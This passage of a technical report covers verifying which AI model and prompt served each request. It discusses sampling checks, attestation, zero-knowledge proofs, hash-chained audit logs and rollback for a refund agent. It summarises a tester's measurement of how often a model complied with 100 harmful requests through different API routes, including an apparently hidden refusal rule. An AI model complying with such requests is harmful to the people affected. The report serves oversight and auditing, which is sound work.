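The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the rest over many tokens and compares the result with that from honest runs on trusted hardware. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, with about a million tokens for each configuration. More than 98% of an honest host's tokens matched the verifier's exactly. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler faults, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

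Which setups count as honest is partly a policy decision. On one model, Hugging Face's serving software differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit memory did, and the researchers left it out of their main baseline. When they mixed two GPU types in the baseline for the same model, the standard score no longer reliably detected a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, although other ways of combining the gaps did.

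Token-DiFR is weak on a single short reply. The recommended batch size is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, so if the refund agent's replies average 50 tokens, each result applies to a batch of 100 to 200 replies. A slightly faulty setup often matches a correct one on over 95% of tokens. At 95%, and treating tokens as independent, a 20-token reply would be identical about 36% of the time, and an identical reply contains no evidence of the fault. A completely different model would presumably diverge sooner, but the experiments covered only faults in serving the correct model.

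For short replies, the paper offers Activation-DiFR, which compares activations. The host and the verifier multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a few, and measure the distance between the results. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. To detect the 8-bit memory with that accuracy, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes per token when the host and verifier used the same type of GPU, compared with 0.56 for TOPLOC. With different GPUs, it needed 7.25 bytes and TOPLOC needed 32. Activation-DiFR can't show which model chose the words either, so the researchers suggest combining it with Token-DiFR where confidence matters most.

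Token-DiFR requires the host to accept a seed and disclose its sampling method. Hosts that run vLLM can do both, since its code is public. At temperature 0 no seed is needed, because the verifier only has to check that each token had the highest score. An operator can already test an open model this way, but a host could serve temperature 0 requests honestly and cheat on the others.

All of these methods require the verifier to have the model's weights, so they suit open models and providers checking their own servers. A customer of a closed model would have to rely on an auditor to whom the provider had given the weights.

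### Attestation by the server's hardware

With attestation, the customer doesn't need the weights. Some processors can run software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter. Nvidia offers this on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which include the H100. An attested call works like this:

1. The provider or an auditor publishes hashes of the approved serving software and weights.
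2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software it loads into the secure environment. That software contains the expected hash of the weights and stops if the weights it receives don't match.
3. The software creates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the secure environment.
4. The client sends a random number. The processor signs a report containing the software's hash, the random number and a hash of the public key, and the GPU supplies a signed report about itself.
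5. The client checks that both signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the hashes are on its approved list and that the random number is the one it sent.
6. The client encrypts the request so that only the holder of the private key can read it, and sends it.

The key in the report prevents a provider from passing on a genuine report from one machine while answering from another. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.

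Cai and colleagues measured the cost on a single H100 running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

| | One request at a time | 64 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, ordinary | 65 ms | 68 ms |
| Time to first token, attested | 71 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second, ordinary | 117 | 971 |
| Tokens per second, attested | 99 | 943 |

Attestation reduced throughput by 15% for a single request and by 3% for 64 simultaneous requests. The 3% loss is more relevant to a busy provider. However, a frontier model runs across many GPUs that constantly exchange data, and protecting that traffic could make the loss larger than in this test.

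### Adding the prompt and tools to the report

A report made when the server starts can't include the refund agent's system prompt, because thousands of customers with different prompts may share the server. The server can instead sign a receipt for each response with its attested private key. The receipt would contain:

- the hash of the weights
- the hash of the operator's system prompt, settings and tool definitions, calculated as in the manifest
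- the hash of any instructions that the provider added
- the hash of the customer's conversation and of the reply
- a random number or call ID from the operator

The operator compares the second item with H7 in its manifest. A match shows that no gateway changed the approved parts of the request on the way. The third item covers text the operator can't hash itself, such as Anthropic's tool prompt. If that prompt changed, its hash would change too, and Anthropic wouldn't have to reveal the text. A keyed hash would stop customers from guessing a short instruction from its hash.

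If a server runs only one agent, the operator can skip the receipts for these fixed parts. Attestation reports usually have a short field for custom data, where the software can put one hash that covers both the public key and H7.

### Who offers attested models

Attested serving is available for open models. dcolley's informal survey, *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026), names Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell GPUs as the practical way to deploy it and gives Tinfoil's Modelwrap as an example. Modelwrap ties a weight commitment to the hash of the secure environment, much as in the second step above. An operator could also rent such GPUs and run an open model itself.

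Customers of closed frontier models have less evidence to rely on. As of June 2026, the standard APIs for these models returned no signed statement of which system had answered. The survey lists a white paper on attestation that Anthropic published with the security company Irregular in June 2025, but it describes a design, not a service customers can use. A large customer may be able to negotiate more, so it is worth asking the provider for a sample report and the list of approved hashes.

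Cai and colleagues point out that attestation requires the customer to trust the chip maker instead of the provider's honesty. Anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can forge reports. The client also needs a reason to trust the software hashes on its approved list. If the software is closed, a matching hash proves only that the software hasn't changed, unless an auditor has read the code and compiled it to the same hash.

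Attestation also can't reveal a bug in approved software. The 2025 bug that made Anthropic's servers miss the most probable words was in code the company had released on purpose. An attested server running that code would have produced a valid report with every bad answer.

### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. For each reply, it then proves that the model with this fingerprint produces that reply when given the prompt. The proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing else about the weights.

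The proof has to cover every multiplication in the model without making the client repeat them. Most systems use a method called sumcheck for this, since each number in a matrix product is a long sum. Take the function *f*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*y*, and suppose the provider claims that its four values for *x* and *y* equal to 0 or 1 add up to 14:

1. The provider adds up over *y* and sends the result as a formula in *x*, which is 5 + 4*x*.
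2. The client checks that the formula's values at 0 and 1 add up to 14. They are 5 and 9.
3. The client picks a random number, say 10, and works out that the formula gives 45 there.
4. The provider sends *f*(10, *y*), which is 21 + 3*y*. The client checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 45. They are 21 and 24.
5. The client picks another random number, say 7, and gets 42. It checks this against the true value of *f*(10, 7), which is also 42.

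If the provider had claimed a total of 15, it would have had to send a wrong formula at the start. Two different straight lines meet at one point at most, so checking at a random number from a huge range almost certainly exposes the difference. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. The client gets the value for the last check from the commitment, which the provider can open at one point. In practice, the provider derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so it doesn't need a live exchange with the client.

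For functions that aren't simple sums, such as the exponential in the formula for token probabilities, the provider proves that every input-output pair it used appears in a table of permitted pairs. The whole process is slow because the proof has to account for every intermediate value, it uses whole-number arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for, and the provider has to encode and hash huge amounts of data (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

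### From minutes to seconds

In 2024, zkLLM, then the leading system for large models, took 986 seconds to commit to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model and another 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens. Some later papers multiplied the proving time by the number of output tokens and concluded that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. That calculation assumes a new proof for each token, but Xia and colleagues note that newer systems prove a whole generated sequence at once.

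*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster method. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. The proof is about 3.4 MB. By comparison, zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a 183 kB proof for a 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method assumes that a different model would give visibly different values on the path, so its guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one.

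Full proofs have also become much faster. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Solberg (2026) described a rival system in *Sable* the same month. The start-up Attestable had announced its own system in August.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable | Attestable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2 13B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
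| Tokens proved per second | 2.6 | About 110 | 44 | 53 |
| Hardware | One A100 | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | One H100 |
| Proof size | Under 200 kB | 19 MB | 135 MiB | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| Longest text | 2,048 tokens tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens tested | 16,000 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by the company's account |

The speeds aren't directly comparable. FlashProve's model uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, while Sable's uses all 32 billion. Attestable's figures come from the company's blog. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable labels them alpha results, and Attestable hasn't published its code.

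Proving a response still takes far more computation than generating it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. The provider must also commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes and must be repeated after about 16 million requests. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in its own serving software, and cost 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Each model call needs its own proof, so a refund that takes three calls needs three proofs.

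Proving a response also adds delay. FlashProve reaches its top speed on batches of 24 requests, and at 110 tokens per second a full batch takes nearly four minutes. An operator could hold a large refund that long, but a customer in a live chat wouldn't wait that long for every reply.

### What these proofs leave out

A proof needs exact arithmetic, so these systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. That version often behaves slightly differently. Solberg reports that Sable's most probable next token differed from the ordinary model's at 13.7% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. For FlashProve, the figures were 6.8% and 9.4% on two sets of text.

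If the ordinary model and its whole-number version have a 7% chance of disagreeing at each token, and positions are treated as independent, a 100-token reply would match throughout less than 0.1% of the time. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 stored replies from the ordinary model matched the whole-number version's top choice at every token. A provider therefore can't add such a proof to its existing service. It has to serve the whole-number model or accept looser matching, which proves less.

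Proofs of a reply also differ in what they check. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only that a single token is the most probable one after the given text. An optional policy checks every token, but against a looser standard. Neither policy checks random sampling or detects that someone has cut a reply short. The refund agent's reply could therefore lose a final sentence saying that a human must approve the payment, and the proof would still pass. Sable covers every token, the random choices and the point at which the reply ends. This comparison comes from Solberg, who developed Sable.

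Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable is therefore meant for open models, where anyone can recompute the fingerprint from the published weights. With a closed model, outsiders can't connect the fingerprint to the weights. However, an evaluator can demand proofs while it tests the model, and customers can later check that their replies have the same fingerprint.

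FlashProve has further limits. A refund policy, five tool definitions and a conversation could easily exceed 1,024 tokens. The model's architecture isn't secret, and Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights. The team proved the protocol secure with a program that checks mathematical arguments, but doesn't promise that its paper, the checked protocol and the running code match.

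*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher with no stated connection to Anthropic, claims to solve several of these problems. It describes proofs for ordinary, unmodified serving with random sampling and hidden prompts, and reports checking an 8 MiB proof in 10 milliseconds. If others confirm these claims, providers could prove which model produced the replies they already serve, which would remove the largest obstacle.

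No provider of a closed frontier model offers customers these proofs yet. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve.

### Certified weights and the system around them

Even a perfect proof of which weights produced a response can omit whatever else determined that response. In June 2026, an independent tester sent 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through both Google's own API and OpenRouter at the same time. Eleven other models judged the replies, and by the panel's median, Gemini complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

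The tester then used OpenRouter to choose between two Google services, Vertex and AI Studio, which both returned the same dated version name. By a stricter count, based on a tag in the replies, the model complied 27% of the time on one and 2% on the other. Turning off the safety filters that Google lets customers control made no difference on Google's own API. When the model refused on the AI Studio route, it sometimes cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the tester's prompt. It never did so on the Vertex route. That suggests a hidden instruction, although the model may have made up the rule.

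A certificate for the weights would have revealed the difference if the two services ran different weights. If both ran the same weights, the certificate would have been valid on both and would not have revealed the instruction or setting that made the difference. The experiment can't show which happened, and OpenRouter itself could have altered the requests.

The sample is also small, covering one model name, one gateway and 100 prompts, mostly sent once per run at temperature 1. When the tester repeated the first comparison three days later, the overall gap remained, but 36 of the 100 outcomes through OpenRouter flipped. Over twelve days, the compliance rate under the same dated name fell from 57% to 19%. The experiment shows that a version name can hide large differences, but not how often this happens.

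Anthropic's routing fault and the Codex rerouting are stronger evidence for the same point because their causes are known. A certificate for the weights would not have detected Anthropic's fault. For the Codex rerouting, a proof would have correctly identified GPT-5.2 but not shown which rule sent the request to it.

An attested receipt can cover more of the system than a proof about the weights, because the provider can run the router and safety classifiers inside secure environments and add their hashes to the receipt. The operator could then see that a classifier had changed between two refunds, even if the provider kept the classifier secret. The operator would still need separate evidence for the code behind the agent's tools.

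| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out | Who must cooperate | Do closed weights stay secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Weights and full prompt, for the text returned | Which model chose the words | Host records traces | No, the verifier needs them |
| Token-DiFR | Weights, prompt, precision and sampling, over many tokens | Small faults in a short reply | Host accepts a seed and discloses its sampling method | No, the verifier needs them |
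| Attestation | Software, weights and anything else hashed into the report or receipt | Parts outside the secure environment; bugs in approved software | Provider and chip makers | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whole-number computation from prompt to reply, as far as the system checks it | Router, classifiers and tools | Provider serves a model it can prove | Yes with FlashProve, no with Sable |

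If the refund agent runs on an open model, its operator can choose an attested host, ask it to sign a receipt for each payment, and occasionally use Token-DiFR to check the sampling. If the agent runs on Claude or GPT, the operator has only the provider's unsigned statement of which model approved the refund for order A173.

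## Keeping records that an auditor can check

If an auditor asks, nine months after the refund for order A173, which model approved it and under what instructions, the answer depends on what the operator recorded at the time. The provider may have retired the model by then. Schmalbach, in *How Model Updates Break LLM Reproducibility*, points out that archived outputs can still be audited after a model is retired, but nobody can run the call again. Even if the model were still available, a rerun would prove little. Schmalbach cites a 2026 preprint, *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, in which hosted models reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, compared with 95.6% for models run locally.

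### A complete record for one call

The operator should write a record for every call to the model. One refund usually takes several calls, so each record needs a conversation ID that links it to the others.

The example below is the call in which the model output an instruction for the operator's code to refund order A173. The agent requested Claude Fable 5. The customer had mentioned a hacked account, so a safety classifier declined the request, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

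The last column grades the evidence. "Observed" means the operator's own software sent, received or computed the value. "Asserted" means the provider supplied the value and the operator can't check it. "Proved" means an outsider could verify the value without trusting either company.

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record number and conversation ID | 48213; conversation 7710 | Observed |
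| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 UTC | Observed |
| Address called | Anthropic's API, no gateway | Observed |
| Provider's response ID | The string from the response | Asserted |
| Requested model | `claude-fable-5` | Observed |
| Served model | `claude-opus-4-8` | Asserted |
| Attempts | Fable 5 declined (category "cyber"); Opus 4.8 answered | Asserted |
| Token counts for each attempt | As reported | Asserted |
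| Backend fingerprint | None, since Anthropic has no such field | Not available |
| Manifest version | Release 14 | Observed |
| Part hashes | H1 to H7, all matching Release 14 | Observed |
| Hash of the full request | One value | Observed |
| Settings | Every setting sent, including any for the fallback model | Observed |
| Hash of the raw response | One value | Observed |
| Tool call | Refund tool, order A173, $40 | Observed |
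| Hash of the tool's result | One value | Observed |
| Latest endpoint test | Opus 4.8, 14:00, no change detected | Observed |
| Signed receipt or proof | None offered | Would be proved |
| Previous record's hash | One value | Observed |

Nothing in this record is proved, because Anthropic doesn't return signed receipts. If the agent used an open model on an attested host, a receipt could allow the record to list the served model as "proved".

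The operator observed the result of the endpoint test, but that result applies to the endpoint at 14:00, not to this particular call. The test also has to be of Opus 4.8. A clean result for Fable 5 would be irrelevant because Fable 5 didn't write the answer.

A record of a call to a tool on someone else's server needs two grades, one for the evidence that the reply arrived and one for the evidence that its contents are true. If a delivery company's lookup returns "delivered, damaged", the operator has observed the reply, but only the company asserts that the parcel was damaged.

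Schmalbach also recommends recording the API and SDK versions, any retries, and any human override. He would store the raw response separately from the values that the operator's code extracts from it. If the model wrote 40.00 and the code paid $4,000, an auditor could compare the two records and see that the error was in the code.

### Why the text has to be kept

An auditor can't learn from H1 what the agent's instructions said about refunds over $50, because nobody can turn a hash back into text.

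If the operator has kept the text for H1, the auditor can hash it in the same canonical form and compare the result with the record. If they match, the auditor can read the policy and know that it is the one the record refers to. The operator also has to note which canonical form and hash function it used, because the auditor can't repeat the calculation without them.

Storing the text takes little space if the operator saves each version once and refers to it by hash in the records. Saving an 8-kilobyte prompt with each of 10,000 daily calls would take 80 megabytes a day, while saving it once takes 8 kilobytes until somebody edits it.

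Schmalbach recommends keeping the full request as well as the template, because the request also contains the variables, retrieved documents and tool results. An auditor can use the hash of the full request to confirm that the stored copy is complete.

### How a chain of hashes reveals edits

The operator's observations are only the operator's word as far as the auditor is concerned. An employee who approved a bad prompt could later replace H1 in the affected records with the approved value. A hash chain makes such edits detectable:

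1. The operator's code puts the previous record's hash into each new record.
2. It hashes the whole new record, including that earlier hash.
3. At regular intervals, say every hour, it sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as the auditor or a time-stamping service, which stores it with the date.
4. To check the log, the auditor recalculates all the hashes from the first record onwards and compares them with the values the outside party holds.

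For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous hash by 31, add the refund in dollars, and keep the last three digits. The chain would start from 0.

| Record | Refund | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 0 | 0 + 40 | 040 |
| 2 | $500 | 040 | 1,240 + 500 = 1,740 | 740 |
| 3 | $25 | 740 | 22,940 + 25 = 22,965 | 965 |

The operator lodges 965 with the auditor. Later, an employee wants to hide the $500 refund and changes it to $50.

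| What the employee changes | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Only the amount in record 2 | Record 2 now hashes to 290, but its stored hash is 740 |
| The amount and the hash of record 2 | Record 3 still gives 740 as the previous hash |
| The amount and every later hash | The chain is consistent but ends in 015, and the auditor holds 965 |

Without the lodged value, the employee who recalculated everything would have gone undetected. The lodged value shows that somebody changed the log, but not which record they changed. Lodging values more often narrows down where the change was made, because every record up to the last matching value is intact.

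The toy function is easy to cheat. The employee could also change the third refund to $975, and the chain would end in 965 again. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a value.

A chained log only allows new entries, so the code can't go back and fill in a missing result. It should write one entry when the model's response arrives, before issuing the refund, and another when the refund tool returns. If the program crashes in between, the log still contains the model's request for a refund.

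### False entries and missing calls

The chain shows only that nobody has changed the records since the operator last lodged a hash. An employee can still rewrite any records added since then, so an operator that lodges a hash every hour leaves up to an hour of records exposed.

An entry can also be false from the start. If the operator's code writes the approved H1 into every record without hashing anything, the chain will still verify. An auditor can look for this by reading the code that writes the log, or by comparing the stored requests with copies held by a gateway that someone else runs.

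Missing calls are another gap. Consecutive record numbers expose a deleted record but not a call that the code never logged. To find those, the auditor needs a count from somebody else:

- The payment company's list shows every refund that was paid, and each one should lead to a record.
- The provider's invoice shows how many tokens the operator paid for.

To make the log agree with an invoice, the operator has to record the category of each declined attempt. Anthropic reports the tokens of every declined attempt, but if the model declines before writing anything, Anthropic charges for the attempt only if the category is "bio", "frontier_llm" or "reasoning_extraction". Fable 5's declined attempt in the example was in the category "cyber", so its tokens appear in the record but not on the bill.

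A dishonest operator could also keep two chains and show them to different auditors. This is much harder if all hashes are sent to one outside party that every auditor consults.

### What existing logging tools record

Many companies already collect data about their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for such data. It describes each operation, such as a call to a model, in a record called a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the names for calls to language models. As they stood in April 2026, they covered about half of the refund agent's record:

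| Record field | OpenTelemetry name | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | `gen_ai.request.model` | Yes, if available |
| Served model | `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, if available |
| Response ID | `gen_ai.response.id` | Yes, if available |
| Settings | `gen_ai.request.temperature` and others | Yes, if available |
| System prompt | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Tool definitions | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | No |
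| Messages and replies | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Part hashes, manifest version, declined attempts | None in the general conventions | The operator has to add them |

An operator that accepts OpenTelemetry's defaults will log model names but no prompts. Even if the operator turns on prompt logging, the software may let users shorten or filter the prompts, and a shortened prompt won't match the original's hash. The recorded provider name can also be wrong, because many hosts imitate OpenAI's interface and the software infers which provider it is calling. OpenTelemetry therefore suggests checking the server's address and the model names as well. OpenAI-specific values such as `system_fingerprint` belong in OpenTelemetry's separate conventions for calls to OpenAI, *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations*.

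The names are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 replaced the separate event for each chat message with three combined fields. Older logging software isn't supposed to switch to the new names unless the operator asks for them, so two services in one company can write the same information under different names. An audit query for only one name will miss records. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, and that by 21 August they had no official release there and their status was still "Development". An operator that uses the conventions should store the version number with each record.

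Companies often keep only a sample of their spans to save money. A sample is enough to measure speed, but an auditor looking for one bad refund needs a record of every call. The operator should keep the audit log separate from the spans and link the two by response ID.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a better way of recording fallbacks in Inspect, its open-source program for testing AI models. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect records which model produced each answer. When a fallback model answered, Inspect also records the requested model, the fallback model, the number of requests involved and Anthropic's list of attempts. It uses the same format when sticky routing sends a later turn straight to the fallback model, so those turns are counted too.

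Inspect then counts the fallbacks in each test case, including those in subagents and in the models that grade the answers. A user can list every affected case with one filter, or run a short scanner that returns each fallback answer with a reference to the original event. The operator of a refund agent could do the same for each customer conversation.

UK AISI writes that the API doesn't report why the first model declined if a fallback then answers, but Anthropic's current format includes the refusal category in the fallback block. UK AISI's description may predate that format. An operator that keeps the raw response will have the category if the API returns it.

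### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, but it uses "provider" differently from this report. Under the Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, and the deployer is whoever uses the system. A shop that builds its own refund agent would be both, even though Anthropic hosts the model.

A refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses that are. But if the same company built an agent to assess credit applications, these duties would probably apply to it:

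| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider of the system | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

The periods in Articles 19 and 26 are minimums, and the logs must be kept for as long as is appropriate for the system's purpose. Other laws can set a different period. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers that are financial institutions keep these logs with the records they already keep under financial services law.

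These duties do not apply yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Under the amended *Article 113*, they now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

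*Article 12* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, doesn't mention prompts, hashes or model names. Its only itemised list is for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, which must log when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires the logs to help identify risks and "substantial modification", and to help monitor the system in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the system's original assessment didn't plan for and that affects its compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

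A new model or a rewritten prompt could meet that definition, and a log that records neither would be poor evidence of when the change happened. This is a good reason to log hashes, but the article doesn't specify a method, and a reliable version number might also satisfy it. An operator shouldn't claim that the Act requires prompt hashes, or assume that logging them is enough to comply.

### Personal data and deletion

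Full records contain customers' messages, which OpenTelemetry warns are likely to include personal data. EU data protection law requires companies to delete such data when they no longer need it. datenschutz-notizen, a data protection blog, treats the AI Act's six-month retention period as a baseline for retention schedules. An operator whose agent isn't high-risk can't rely on that rule and needs another reason to keep the messages, such as needing them while customers can still dispute a refund.

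If the records in a hash chain contain customers' messages, deleting a message changes its record's hash and breaks the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing the messages elsewhere and putting only their hashes in the chain. After the operator deletes a message, the auditor can no longer read what the customer wrote but can still verify the chain and check the model, the system prompt and the time.

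Short messages, like short prompts, are easy to guess from a plain hash, so the operator should add a long random value to each message before hashing it, store that value with the message, and delete the two together. Order numbers need similar treatment if they could still be used to identify the customer.

System prompts and tool definitions normally contain no customer data, so the operator can keep them for years. Keeping them also means H1 to H7 remain useful after the conversations are gone.

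### An audit query

Suppose the auditor wants to find every refund that the agent approved under an unapproved prompt or an unapproved fallback model. The records answer this in five steps:

1. Take the payment company's list of refunds and find the tool call for each one. A refund without a tool call in the log is a finding in itself.
2. Use the conversation ID to collect all the model calls that led up to the payment, since an earlier call may have shaped the decision.
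3. Use the time of each call to find the manifest that was in force.
4. Compare H1 in each record with H1 in that manifest.
5. Compare the served model with the models that the manifest allows, and use the list of attempts to see whether a fallback explains any difference.

Here are four possible results. Release 13 of the agent allowed no fallback, and Release 14 allows Opus 4.8.

| Refund | Manifest in force | H1 | Served model | Finding |
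|---|---|---|---|---|
| A158, $35 | Release 13 | Matches | `claude-opus-4-8` | Unapproved fallback |
| A173, $40 | Release 14 | Matches | `claude-opus-4-8` | Approved |
| A201, $400 | Release 14 | Different | `claude-fable-5` | Unapproved prompt |
| A212, $20 | Release 14 | No record | No record | Payment without a record |

For A201, the auditor can look up the text stored for the unfamiliar hash and find a refund limit of $500 where the approved prompt has $50. This finding depends on the operator's own hashes. The finding for A158 and the clean result for A173 depend on the model name that Anthropic returned. The auditor's report should state what each result depends on.

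The query also depends on the manifests being unaltered. If an employee later added the $500 prompt to Release 14, A201 would pass. The operator should therefore record every new manifest in the same hash chain as the calls, with the name of the person who approved it.

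## Acting on a mismatch and rolling back

If a refund call has the wrong prompt hash, the operator knows that something was wrong with that call and is justified in blocking the payment immediately. An alarm from a statistical test means only that the latest replies would be unusual if nothing had changed, so at first it justifies just another test.

| Signal | First action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
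| A hash differs from the manifest | Block the request before it leaves | Restore the approved version and send the request again |
| The response names an unapproved model | Hold any tool call in that response | Retry once, then switch to a tested substitute |
| The response names an approved fallback | Log it | Investigate only if fallbacks become much more frequent |
| The response names no model | Allow read-only tools and hold payments | Ask the provider or gateway why the name is missing |
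| A statistical test raises an alarm | Repeat the test | If the alarm persists, run the agent's own test cases |
| The test cases show harm | Roll back, switch to a substitute or stop | Find the calls and payments already affected |

To hold a tool call, the operator's code compares the model name with the manifest before it runs the model's instruction.

### How many alarms are false

An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 88 false alarms a year on one unchanged endpoint, so an operator that monitors 20 endpoints gets almost five a day. The field studies of hosted models suggest one or two large changes per endpoint each year. If each real change causes one alarm, only about one alarm in 45 to 90 is real.

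The operator can reduce false alarms by acting only when several tests agree. The last column of the table describes a fault that triggers 20% of hourly tests, either because it is small or because it affects only some requests.

| Rule | False alarms per year | Chance of catching the fault within a day |
|---|---|---|
| Act on any alarm | 88 | 99.5% |
| Act on two alarms in a row | 0.9 | 55% |
| Act on three alarms in one day | 0.6 | 89% |

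The third rule is better than the second for weak or intermittent faults, but the second is faster for a large change because two tests can be enough.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If the baseline was unusual by chance, every later comparison may fail, and repeating the test won't help. The operator can collect two baselines at the start, use one for the hourly tests, and save the other for confirmation. Collecting each baseline over a full day also helps, because the provider's traffic affects the replies.

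While the confirmation test runs, the operator can have a human approve every refund. If the alarm is false, the approvals will have taken a few minutes of staff time.

### Whether the change matters

Once a change is confirmed, the operator reruns the agent's test cases to see whether it matters. The number of runs depends on how small a drop the operator wants to detect. For 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate, each version needs roughly

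n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates before and after. A fall from 90% to 50% takes about 17 runs of each version to detect. A fall from 90% to 87% takes about 1,770, which helps explain how a company can test a change for weeks and miss a small loss of quality.

If the agent must never refund more than $50 without asking a human, a single violation is enough reason to act, whatever the agent's average performance. The operator should write down such rules before the release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running.

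The operator also needs access to the test cases when an alarm goes off. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the company's Evals platform, where developers could store and run such tests, for shutdown on 30 November 2026. An operator that keeps its own copies of the cases and old results can run the tests elsewhere.

### What the operator can restore

| Layer | What the operator can restore | Limit |
|---|---|---|
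| System prompt | The previous text | The operator must have kept it |
| Settings | The previous values | The model must still accept them |
| Tool definitions | The pinned definitions | The remote code may no longer match them |
| Code behind its own tools | The previous container image | It can't undo actions the code has taken |
| Agent framework | The previous version | The supplier must still offer it |
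| Hosted model | An earlier snapshot | Only until the provider retires it |
| Provider's router, classifiers, added instructions and serving software | Nothing | The operator can only change host or platform |

Rollback can fail even for the first two rows. OpenAI also scheduled its stored prompts for shutdown on 30 November 2026, so an operator that had only a prompt ID and version number had to copy the prompt text into its own code before then.

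According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, version 2026-10-21 of its API rejects any request that sets the temperature. Earlier versions reject values other than the default on Claude 4.7 and later models. An old manifest that sets the temperature to 0 may therefore produce an error instead of a rollback. The B3IT test also can't be used on Claude 4.7 and later models, because it needs a temperature close to 0.

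Restoring a whole release is usually safer than restoring one part of it. Each model behaves a little differently, so Anthropic spent weeks adjusting its coding agent, Claude Code, before releasing Claude Opus 4.7. If Release 13 of the refund agent used an older model with an older prompt, restoring only the prompt would pair it with the new model, a combination that nobody has tested.

After a rollback, the operator should repeat the test that revealed the problem. An intermittent fault can disappear for an hour by itself, and the operator might then credit an unrelated prompt edit.

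### How long earlier models remain available

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Requests to a retired model return a 404 error. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 30 November both the dated ID and the shorter alias stopped working. An operator that had kept this model for rollbacks had 61 days to test another.

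These dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude have their own schedules, so a model can become unavailable on one platform while it is still available on another.

OpenAI's policy gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

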